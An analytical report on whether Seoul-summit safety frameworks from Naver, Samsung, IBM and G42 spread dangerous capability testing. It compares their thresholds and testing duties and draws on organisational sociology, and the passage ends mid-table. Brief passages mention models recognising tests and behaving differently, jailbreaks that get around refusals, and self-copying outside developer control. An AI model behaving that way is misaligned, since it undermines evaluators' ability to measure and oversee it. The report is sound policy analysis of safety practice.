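# Do safety frameworks from companies behind the AI frontier spread dangerous capability testing?

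## What did companies promise at Seoul, and what is a dangerous capability test?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning harms on the scale of a biological attack or a major cyberattack. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

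The promises depend on the word "frontier", which in AI policy means the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given date. General-purpose models are systems, like the ones behind chatbots, that can write, program and answer questions without a separate design for each task. A few signatories build frontier models, but others do not, including Naver, a South Korean search company; Samsung Electronics; IBM; and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Their frameworks are harder to interpret. A company with dangerous models has an obvious use for a safety framework, but a company well behind the frontier may be preparing for stronger models or only trying to look responsible, and readers can seldom tell which from the framework alone.

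### The signatories and the deadline

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the commitments, lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

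On 7 February 2025, officials added names to the UK government's web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, the new signatories were the chip designer NVIDIA; Magic, a Californian company that works on automating code and research; and two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025), so these companies joined three days before the deadline.

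OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest models in May 2024, with Meta not far behind and xAI catching up over the following year. Most of the other signatories were clearly behind the frontier. Samsung and NVIDIA focused on hardware, and general-purpose models were a sideline for them.

The commitment to publish a safety framework is sometimes confused with the similarly named "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a separate promise. The Korea Times (2024) reported that fourteen companies, including Samsung, Naver and IBM, made that pledge at a side event of the same summit. The pledge covered diversity, inclusion and equal benefit from AI. Eight companies made both promises.

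### The eight commitments

The text is short, about two pages. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains eight numbered paragraphs. The first five carry most of the substance. Signatories will:

- assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of a model, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I);
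- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close (II);
- explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (III);
- lay down the steps they will take when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is sufficient (IV);
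- keep investing in their ability to do all this, including their ability to assess risk (V).

Under the remaining three, signatories promise to assign staff and resources to the work (VI), report publicly on how they are carrying it out (VII), and explain how, if at all, they involve governments, academics and other outsiders (VIII). Paragraph VII has an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

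The Seoul commitments require less testing than a quick reading suggests. Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should consider model capabilities" and take account of evaluation results "as appropriate". The thresholds in paragraph II need not concern capabilities. A signatory may instead define them by estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The only firm condition is that it must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Signatories also affirm that they will follow current best practice, including "red-teaming" (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats. A developer of frontier models would therefore struggle to keep the commitments without some testing for dangerous capabilities, but it has wide freedom over what to test, how thoroughly, and whether to share the results with anyone.

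Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments. Earlier, at Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but three of them had not yet done so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments and added that governments would have to accompany them with regulation.

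### Where that leaves a company behind the frontier

For Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42, the most important part of the text is the limit on which models it covers. References to models in the commitments "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", and the signatories define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

Every organisation on the list promised to publish a framework, with no exemption for companies whose models are weaker. The duties to assess, set thresholds and halt apply only to frontier models. On a literal reading, a signatory with no frontier model had to publish a framework for frontier models but did not have to test any of its own models. The text sets no lighter duties for weaker models. It also does not say who decides whether a model counts as frontier, or require developers to run a test to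 find out.

On a more generous reading, a company that signs a pledge presumably means to apply it to the best models it has or expects to build, since otherwise signing would commit it to nothing. That is probably closer to what the governments hoped for. But it is an inference about intentions, and a company that declined to test its models could defend itself by citing the pledge's wording.

Another weakness of the definition is that it is relative. A model that matched the world's best in May 2024 would not meet it two years later, although the model would be just as capable and just as useful to someone planning an attack. An earlier, looser definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) would have covered more companies. It counted a model as frontier if the model came close to the average of the most capable existing models and differed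 from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has since written a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI, a category missing from the Seoul text.

### What a dangerous capability test measures

A dangerous capability test is an attempt to find out whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, or carry out such harm itself. In a harmless example from computer security, testers set up a practice computer with no internet connection, plant a known flaw in it, and hide a line of random text in a protected file. Then they give the model a command line and ask for the hidden text. If the model returns the right line, it found the flaw and used it. Security professionals train on the same exercise, which they call "capture the flag". Testers repeat it on increasingly difficult machines to learn roughly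 how well defended a computer has to be before the model fails to break in.

To test the same model for toxic output, testers send it a few thousand prompts, some ordinary and some provocative, and count the replies that contain insults or slurs. To test for bias, they might change the name or sex of a person in an otherwise identical question and see whether the answer changes. Both tests measure what the model tends to write, while the break-in exercise measures what it can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed.

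This difference changes how testers should treat a refusal. A refusal is usually a good result in the toxicity test, but in the capability test it shows almost nothing about what the model can do, because a determined user may get around it by rephrasing the request, and anyone who has the model's weights may be able to remove it with further training. Testers therefore have to work on elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do through better prompts, repeated attempts, software tools or extra training. A success shows that the capability exists, but a failure is evidence that it is absent only to the extent that the testers tried hard enough, so a company with a small safety team can get a reassuring score just by stopping early.

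Shevlane and colleagues gave one of the first general accounts of this kind of testing, which they presented as an extension of existing tests. Developers in 2023 already measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text, but very few tests covered harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper lists nine capabilities to test for, among them carrying out cyberattacks, helping people acquire weapons, manipulating people, and self-copying that lets a model keep running outside its developer's control. It also distinguishes a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its inclination to do so. Dangerous capability tests measure only the ability.

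The tests vary enormously in how much work they take. A developer can run a question set such as WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in an afternoon. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining such measurements into one profile, groups WMDP with much more laborious work, including METR's evaluations of models on realistic tasks that they must complete on their own. A question set can serve as a proxy benchmark, a standard test whose score stands in for a capability that takes far more work to measure directly. It is often unclear whether good answers on paper correspond to real help in a laboratory or on a network.

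Even thorough tests have limits. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

### From a test result to a duty

A developer has to decide in advance which test results will oblige it to act, because a score has no consequences by itself. It does this by setting a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

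Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows how a company can tie safeguards to capability tests. OpenAI first works out a threat model, a plausible path from a model's abilities to severe harm, and uses it to set two thresholds for each kind of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human help. OpenAI then tests the model and compares the results with these thresholds. A model at High must have robust safeguards before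 release and suitable security during development. A model at Critical must also have the safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Developers have to use judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the threshold describes an event in the world (a novice makes a weapon) that no responsible tester will stage. They rely on indirect results: question scores, expert opinion, and perhaps a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds. They also report that several developers had inconclusive test results in 2025. These companies could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show it had, so they applied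 the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

A company behind the frontier will normally not trigger the "then" half of the rule, because its models are probably well below any threshold of this kind. That leaves the "if" half, which means running the tests, judging the results, and repeating both when the model changes. If the company does not do this either, its framework has had no practical effect so far.

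### Three readings of the same documents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote safety frameworks before most other signatories of the Seoul commitments had considered one. In the British press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju called the commitments a step toward "broader implementation" of practices such as OpenAI's own. If she was right, having to write a framework leads a company such as Naver or G42 to name the risks, hire or train people who can measure them, and begin testing. This spread of a practice from the organisations that began it to others is called diffusion. If it is happening, outsiders should be able to find evidence of it, above all results from dangerous capability tests.

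One view is that the commitments set a precedent. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the agreement "sets a precedent for global standards on AI safety". He was talking about governments and industry as a whole, but the same idea applies inside a single company. A developer that accepts thresholds while its models are weak, and while the thresholds do not yet constrain it, has rules to hold itself to when it trains a stronger model. On this view, it matters little whether the company tested anything in the first year, because the evidence would come from how it treated its next models.

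The number of signatories may lead readers to assume that twenty companies test for dangerous capabilities. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls the original sixteen "frontier-model developers" and gives Samsung as one of its examples. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, is stricter. It had twelve entries in December 2025 and left out the documents from Samsung and IBM. The larger number would be misleading if some signatories had engaged in what sociologists of organisations call symbolic adoption, which means taking on the documents or labels of a practice without carrying it out. A company can do this in good faith, believing that its models are too weak to need testing, but the count would still be wrong.

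## What did Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 publish?

Naver published first, on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before the deadline. G42 and IBM published in the last week before the deadline, on 6 and 7 February 2025. Samsung's document is undated, but METR linked to it in the March 2025 edition of its survey of safety frameworks, so it was public by then.

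The four companies made the same promise, but the documents they published have little else in common. G42 wrote capability thresholds, a testing procedure and a rule for pausing development. Naver wrote a review schedule that may not apply to any of its models. Samsung described the safety testing of its consumer products, and IBM summarised its existing governance.

### Naver's review of frontier models

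Naver (2024) focuses on two kinds of risk. "Loss of control" means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". "Misuse" means that people use AI systems to develop hazardous biochemical weapons "or otherwise use them against their original purpose". Taken literally, that last phrase covers even harmless uses that a system wasn't designed for. Neither definition mentions cyberattacks, which most other frameworks treat as a main danger.

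To manage loss of control, Naver sorts AI systems by technological level into three classes, which determine how often they are reviewed. It lists the review cycle for "hyperscale" AI as "Non-existent". "Frontier" AI, the most capable systems that exist now or will arrive in the next few years, gets a review every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Naver will decide on a cycle for "future" AI once such systems exist.

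A sixfold rise in performance is hard to define, but Naver adds that the amount of computing used in training can serve as an indicator. Developers know how much computing they have used, so they can apply this trigger. Anthropic has a similar one in version 2.2 of its framework, as excerpted by METR. It considers a fuller round of tests when effective computing has grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months' worth of improvements to a finished model have accumulated. On paper, then, Naver promised to evaluate its frontier models twice as often as Anthropic did.

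Naver doesn't tell the reviewers which test to run for loss of control, what score would count as bad, or what to do after a bad score. Anthropic, by contrast, runs tests and compares the results with written thresholds. Naver says the purpose of the reviews is to find out whether these risks grow as AI systems advance, which is closer to a research question than to a safety check. METR checks each framework for nine common elements, and it credits Naver with stating how often it will evaluate but not with capability thresholds or elicitation.

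### Naver's matrix for misuse

For misuse, Naver uses a two-by-two matrix. Its staff ask whether a system serves a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. Each combination has a prescribed outcome:

- general purpose, low need: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards;
- general purpose, high need: withhold it until additional safety measures are in place;
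- special purpose, low need: open it only to authorised users;
- special purpose, high need: do not deploy it.

Naver's one example of a special use is biochemical weaponisation, so "special" seems to mean unusually hazardous, not merely specialised. Under the matrix, if a general chatbot was found to give good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, Naver would hold the chatbot back until it had blocked that advice. If Naver planned a version of the same model for pathogen research, it would give access only to authorised laboratories, or cancel the product if the risk was high.

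This is a real decision rule whose strictest outcome is a refusal to deploy, although Naver introduces that case with the words "In theory". The matrix also applies to AI systems in general over their whole life, with no exemption for weaker models. It therefore covers HyperCLOVA X, the language model behind Naver's own products, whatever its class.

Anyone using the matrix must first decide whether the need for guardrails is low or high, and Naver offers no measure of that. Its teams are to work together to "identify and calculate the probability of risks", but Naver does not say which events they should consider or what evidence they should use. The matrix arguably fails to meet even the one firm condition that the Seoul commitments put on thresholds, that it must be possible to tell when a model has crossed one.

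Naver does name three Korean datasets that it uses for testing, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, but they deal with sensitive questions and social bias. In April 2024 it also held a public red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to provoke harmful content in seven areas, including cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. But participants were looking for unethical replies, so the challenge did not measure how much a model could help a competent attacker.

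### Which class is HyperCLOVA X in?

The quarterly review applies only if Naver has a frontier model, and the framework's tables do not assign HyperCLOVA X to a class. In a company post of 19 August, Naver (2024) described it in one sentence as both a frontier model and the world's third "hyper-scale" one. These are separate classes with different duties in the framework, which Naver (2024) had posted as a web page twelve days earlier. The framework requires at least four reviews of HyperCLOVA X a year if it is frontier AI and none if it is hyperscale AI.

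Naver probably counts HyperCLOVA X as a hyperscale model rather than a frontier one. The PDF edition of the framework has a closing chapter, missing from the August 2024 web page, in which Naver describes itself as the third in the world to build "a hyperscale sovereign language model" centred on Korean. The label also fits Naver's own definitions, because HyperCLOVA X was not among the most capable models of 2024. However, Naver writes in one sentence that large language models in general, not only frontier ones, should have periodic reviews or a fresh assessment after a major improvement. The table is more specific, and a company that wanted to avoid the work could rely on it.

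Naver probably used "frontier" in the August post as praise and did not mean to trigger its own schedule. If so, the framework required no loss-of-control review of any model Naver had at the time. That may have been a sensible allocation of effort, since a Korean-language chatbot of 2024 posed little risk of disempowering humanity. But Naver exempted its models by choosing a label, without running a test. The label ranks a model against other companies' models and gives no direct information about what the model can do.

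In its August post to customers, Naver describes misuse as disinformation and scams and no longer mentions biochemical weapons. Its red team regularly tests HyperCLOVA X in fourteen areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement.

### Samsung's testing of AI on devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers "on-device AI", meaning models that run on a phone, a television or another appliance instead of in a data centre. These models have to fit in the device's memory, so they are much smaller than frontier models. The five-page document describes two processes, one for governing data and models and one for safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung's stated aims are to protect users' privacy, keep products reliable and resist malicious attacks. The document contains nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out by models, loss of control or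 the Seoul commitments.

Samsung promises a safety assessment for every model, consisting of public benchmarks for "toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability" and red teaming. It describes red teaming in more practical detail than Naver does. The testers first meet the model's developers to agree on what might go wrong and set the scope. They then choose benchmark datasets and reference models for comparison, and design hostile tests. They run manual and automated tests in an isolated environment to avoid disturbing live products, and send interim reports to the developers. After the final report, the developers decide on a remedy, such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the testers plan a second assessment to confirm that the problem is gone.

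This duty is stronger than Naver's in one respect, because it applies to every model, however weak. Samsung also promises to evaluate models periodically throughout their lives, but does not say how often. If a model gets a bad result, its developers have to fix or replace it.

Almost all of it, however, concerns how a model behaves toward ordinary users and how well it resists attacks. Samsung sets no capability threshold, so no test result would oblige it to stop developing a model. Its red team could add a dangerous capability test at the planning stage without any change to the framework, but the framework does not require one. This is hard to fault for a model that summarises text messages on a phone, where a leak of private data is the more likely harm. The framework suits Samsung's products, but it does not address the questions that signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to answer.

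### IBM's summary of its existing governance

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) is a post on the company's news site. Unlike Samsung, IBM starts from the Seoul commitments, and it says the post gives "more details" on how its governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post then describes what IBM already had: its Principles for Trust and Transparency, its Pillars of Trustworthy AI, an ethics governance framework, and an internal programme that helps it trace the data behind its models.

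The only testing procedure in the post comes from the Responsible Use Guide for Granite, IBM's family of language models. IBM had published the guide four months earlier, in October 2024. It describes four steps in building a model: data preparation, training and alignment, "Model Evaluation and Vulnerabilities Screening", and continuous feedback and improvement. A dangerous capability test would belong in the evaluation step. But in the post, IBM only names the steps, without specifying which evaluations it runs, how often it repeats them, or what it does when a model performs badly.

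Much of the remaining text lists partnerships. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development and had grown to more than 140 organisations. IBM also mentions university laboratories, standards for recording where data comes from, and several research methods for reducing bias. This material relates to the parts of the Seoul commitments about resources and outside involvement. The post does not discuss thresholds, and IBM refers to "a wide spectrum of risks" without naming a severe one.

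IBM argues that open models, whose weights anyone can download, get more scrutiny, so outsiders are more likely to find and patch vulnerabilities. Many researchers would agree. But a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, so the decision to release matters far more for an open model than for one that the developer runs on its own servers and can switch off. IBM therefore particularly needs a rule about when not to release a model, and its post does not contain one.

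### G42's thresholds and tests

G42 (2025) published the most specific of the four frameworks. METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, helped to write it. According to G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), they did this after the Seoul summit, and G42 presented the framework at the Paris summit.

The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that G42 began with an internal risk analysis, with advice from outside experts. The analysis looked for hazardous capabilities in several fields, including biology, cyber security and autonomous operation. The framework then adopts an "initial list" of two capability thresholds, which METR quotes:

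- *Biological threats.* The model enables a person with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, for example by giving detailed advice or automating laboratory processes. A model also crosses the threshold if it helps to design novel weapons with substantially greater potential for damage.
- *Offensive cybersecurity.* The model automates powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage.

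Because G42's wording includes "unsecured", it would also cover a model that could only attack badly protected systems, provided the damage could be critical. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks refers to "reasonably hardened targets", or to automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Many important systems are badly protected, so a model too weak to meet OpenAI's threshold might still meet G42's.

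G42 was less careful in its publicity. Its press release announced thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks", but its web summary of the framework lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions. The summary agrees with the passages that METR quotes, so G42 promised more in the release than the framework contained. G42 also went beyond the Seoul commitments, which cover only general-purpose models. It wrote that it needed to develop safety measures for biological design tools, which are specialised models for designing biological molecules.

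G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their life, in two stages. The preliminary stage uses open-source and in-house benchmarks that relate to a hazardous capability. If the results cannot rule out that the model is proficient, G42 runs in-depth evaluations to determine whether it has met the threshold. G42 also commits to elicitation, which seems from its place in the text to belong to the in-depth stage. If so, a model that passes the preliminary stage may never undergo it. G42 adds that it may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language, which is a sensible precaution.

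The framework also lets G42 rely on other developers' testing. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside organisation's model "that has been evaluated to be definitively below the capability threshold", G42 will presume that its own model is below the threshold as well. As an invented example, suppose another developer has tested its model thoroughly and found it definitively below the biological threshold, and that this model answers 60% of a public set of biology questions correctly. If G42's model answers 55% correctly, G42 can stop there, having run only one proxy benchmark itself. This rule could settle most cases for a company behind the frontier, because somebody else will usually have built and tested a stronger model.

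### What follows if a G42 model gets close to a threshold

G42 links its thresholds to two sets of safeguards, with four levels each. The deployment levels concern users who try to misuse a model. At level 1, for models with minimal hazardous capabilities, G42 requires no new measures. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to reliably extract weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Level 3 is for models approaching significant thresholds, and its safeguards must withstand sophisticated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Level 4 safeguards must withstand attempts with state support.

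The security levels concern theft of a model's weights. According to the web summary, a model at level 1 could be suitable for open-source release. At level 2, theft should be highly unlikely. Levels 3 and 4 have almost the same goal of resisting concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes. The summary lists encryption, shared control of access and a "zero-trust" network for level 3, but only "Maximum security measures" for level 4, so level 4 looks like a placeholder.

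G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the deployment level the model needs, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the security level. The security consequence is harsher because thieves can steal a model that G42 has never released. In the press release, G42 describes only the milder responses: additional safeguards, changes to the system's behaviour, or limits on deployment.

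G42 is one of six companies whose frameworks contain all nine of the common elements METR lists. The others are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which are all much larger developers or much closer to the frontier. METR advised G42 on the text, so the match with METR's list is less impressive. Still, the contrast with Naver, Samsung and IBM is large, and outside advice is a common way for a practice to spread.

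G42 planned to implement the framework in three phases. The first six months were for governance structures, basic security and "capability definitions". Months six to twelve were for operational safeguards, red teaming and monitoring, and continuous improvement would follow after a year. The company set up a governance board of four executives to oversee compliance, and promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. By October 2025, when the transparency report came out, G42 had a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee to approve frontier and other high-risk uses before deployment. On the day it published the framework, G42 also announced a public leaderboard of model risks, which is evidence about the company's testing more than about the framework's text.

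### Cohere and NVIDIA

Two other signatories behind the frontier also published frameworks without capability thresholds, according to METR's survey. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, writes mainly about harms its customers might meet, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. NVIDIA names cyber offence, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the potential risks of frontier models. It also refers to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary" and promises to limit access to a model's weights at first if the model shows frontier capabilities. But METR finds no commitment to elicitation or to a frequency of evaluation in either framework, and the passages it quotes from them contain no below-threshold claim. Cohere's framework is therefore closest to Samsung's, and NVIDIA's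 is between Naver's and G42's.

### None of the four made a below-threshold claim

A below-threshold claim says that an actual model falls below a defined threshold. In the version of its framework that METR excerpts, OpenAI wrote that it did not "currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". xAI came close to making such a claim about hacking. It reported that independent testers had tried its models on realistic attack tasks and that the models remained less capable than a human professional. It used this to justify relying on its basic refusal policy against cyber misuse. Statements like these may be wrong or become outdated, but an outsider can ask what the evidence is.

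| | Naver | Samsung | IBM | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 June 2024 | Undated, public by March 2025 | 7 February 2025 | 6 February 2025 |
| Severe risks named | Loss of control; biochemical weapons | None | None | Biological threats; offensive cyber operations |
| Capability threshold | None | None | None | One for each of the two risks |
| Duty to test | Frontier models every three months or after a sixfold rise; no cycle for hyperscale models | Every model, for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability; no interval | An evaluation step in the Granite guide; no interval | Benchmarks throughout a model's life, then in-depth tests if these cannot rule out danger |
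| After a bad result | For misuse: withhold, limit to authorised users, or do not deploy | Fix or replace the model and test again | No rule | Restrict deployment, or pause development if security falls short |
| Below-threshold claim | None | None | None | None in its release, its web summary or the passages METR quotes |

Naver, Samsung and IBM set no danger thresholds, so it is a mistake to say they declared their models to be below such thresholds. The closest Naver came to that claim was calling its model hyperscale.

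Of the four companies, only G42 could have claimed that a model was below its thresholds, because it had thresholds and a method for comparing a model with them. But its press release, its web summary and METR's long quotations from pages 4 to 11 of the full framework don't include this claim about any G42 model. They contain the rule for presuming that a model is below a threshold, but no record of G42 applying it. A possible reason, based on the phased plan, is that in February 2025 G42 had just given itself six months to work on capability definitions, so it was too early to judge its existing models.

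A company that releases a model with only ordinary safeguards implies that it doesn't believe the model could help to make a biological weapon. All four companies probably hold that belief about their own models, and Samsung is almost certainly right about its phone software. But outsiders can't check an implied claim, because it isn't tied to a specific model, test or date.

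## What would show that capability testing has spread to a company?

G42 promised in writing to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and Samsung did not. That doesn't settle which of them runs such tests, because a company can break its promise or test without having made one. To judge whether the practice has spread, outsiders need to know what evidence to look for and how strong each kind is. Sociologists have studied similar questions for decades, though mostly about farmers and corporate managers.

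### Deciding to adopt is not the same as doing

Everett Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, describes five steps in which a person or organisation learns of an innovation, forms an attitude toward it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it into use, and later looks for confirmation that the decision was right. Adoption is only the decision "to make full use of an innovation as the best course of action available". Implementation begins when somebody starts doing something differently. An adopter may later reverse the decision, which Rogers calls discontinuance.

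A published safety framework is stronger evidence of the decision to adopt capability testing than of the steps before and after it. Rogers notes that the decision sometimes comes before persuasion, for instance when an authority orders somebody to adopt. Nobody ordered companies to sign the Seoul commitments, but two governments hosted the summit and the text came with a deadline, so some companies may have signed before anyone on their staff had a view on whether capability tests were worth running.

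Rogers also gives a reason to expect documents to spread faster than tests. People adopt an innovation sooner if they can see its results at other people's homes or workplaces. In California, for example, solar water heaters cluster, with three or four on one city block and none on many others. Any competitor can read a safety framework the day a company publishes it, but tests happen inside the company, and other developers may never hear of them.

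Adopters also change what they adopt. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who used a weed spray in unusual ways, and recorded him simply as an adopter. Diffusion researchers later called such changes re-invention, and some measured how far a user had departed from the standard version. METR's nine common elements allow a similar comparison between the texts of safety frameworks. A test counts as dangerous capability testing if it tries to find out whether a model could help with severe harm. A company that does this in Arabic, or with its own questions, has re-invented the practice but still uses it. Samsung's red teaming covers toxicity and reliability and doesn't test for help with severe harm, so it is a different practice.

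An adopter's motive matters less than what the adopter does, at least in Rogers's own cases. He retells the story of a health worker who tried to persuade families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water. One woman knew nothing of germs and boiled hers because local custom prescribed "hot" water for the sick, but boiling still made it safe. Likewise, a company that tests its models only for good publicity has still tested them. The comparison is imperfect because boiling works whatever the person believes, while a capability test depends on how hard the testers try.

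### Why organisations publish rules that leave their work unchanged

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes on paper, normally differs from what its staff do each day. They argue that organisations often adopt a structure because law, professional opinion or the public expects it, whereas earlier theories assumed that it exists to coordinate the work. The structure brings legitimacy, so investors, customers and officials trust the organisation and are slower to call it negligent. A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. Economic forecasts can reassure investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them".

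Following all these rules exactly would often interfere with the work, so organisations loosen the connection between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Its signs include vague goals, missing performance data, and inspections that are mostly ceremonial. IBM's post has at least vague goals, since it doesn't specify its evaluation step.

Decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy and its practice, is easiest where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Naver's customers can tell whether a chatbot writes good Korean, but few will ever find out whether it would help somebody grow a pathogen. A company can therefore publish documents in place of doing safety work for a long time before anyone notices.

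Meyer and Rowan add that an organisation can escape the conflict by promising reform, but the promise amounts to an admission that its present arrangements are inadequate. A company whose framework covers only future frontier models avoids that admission, because it can promise a great deal for later while maintaining that its current models need nothing more.

Companies can do this without being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan write that the good faith people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the best way to get people to make an effort. Their theory fits the Seoul frameworks only in part. It predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice, but the documents from Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 differ widely on paper too, most likely because companies had no settled template in 2024.

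Governments may themselves accept symbolic adoption of safety frameworks. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to understand that symbolic adoption is enough, contrary to the usual assumption that policymakers mean what they say. If governments at the Seoul summit had that expectation, a company that published a framework and tested nothing did what they wanted. This is speculation about the summit, but it is a reason not to treat every framework without testing as a broken promise.

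### How often do companies adopt a rule and not use it?

The best-known evidence comes from executive pay. From the 1970s onward, many large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which tie part of a chief executive's pay to the company's results over several years. Shareholders tend to like these plans, but chief executives tend to prefer less risky pay, so a board has a motive to announce a plan and then not carry it out.

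Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and studied adoption of the plans separately from their use. A substantial number of companies adopted plans and then made little or no use of them. This was most common in companies with powerful chief executives and in companies that had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use the plans to align executives' interests with those of shareholders, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy.

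Companies behind the frontier adopted capability testing later than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so this result gives some reason to suspect that their adoption is symbolic. But every corporation in the pay study had a chief executive it could have paid under the plan, whereas some signatories of the Seoul commitments may have no model that needs the tests.

Symbolic adoption can also do harm. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) examined more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that investors could reward symbolic steps, and that such steps could deter more substantive reforms of how the companies were run. If the same holds for AI, a framework without tests could make governments less inclined to ask for tests.

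A gap between a company's policy and its practice does not show what caused it. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Something like an unplanned gap could explain Naver's loose use of "frontier" in its post to customers.

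### Tests that do not serve their purpose

A company that runs the tests it promised has closed the gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish this from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the activity has no clear connection to the goal. They consider the second gap more common and more consequential today, because demands for transparency push organisations to carry out their policies and measure the results. They say it leads to more complicated internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from the organisation's main goals.

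An AI developer could run a public set of biology questions on every new model and publish every score, as its policy requires, without knowing whether the scores relate to a novice's chances of making a weapon. Evidence that a company tests its models therefore has to be judged separately from evidence that its tests are any good.

### Five levels of evidence

The levels below concern only whether a company tests, and each requires more than the one before. For each level, there is a public document that would prove a company has reached it, and there are similar-looking documents that prove less.

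| Level | What the company has done | What would prove it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopted a text | A dated framework that names a dangerous capability and states when the company will test for it | General principles, or a promise to "evaluate risks" |
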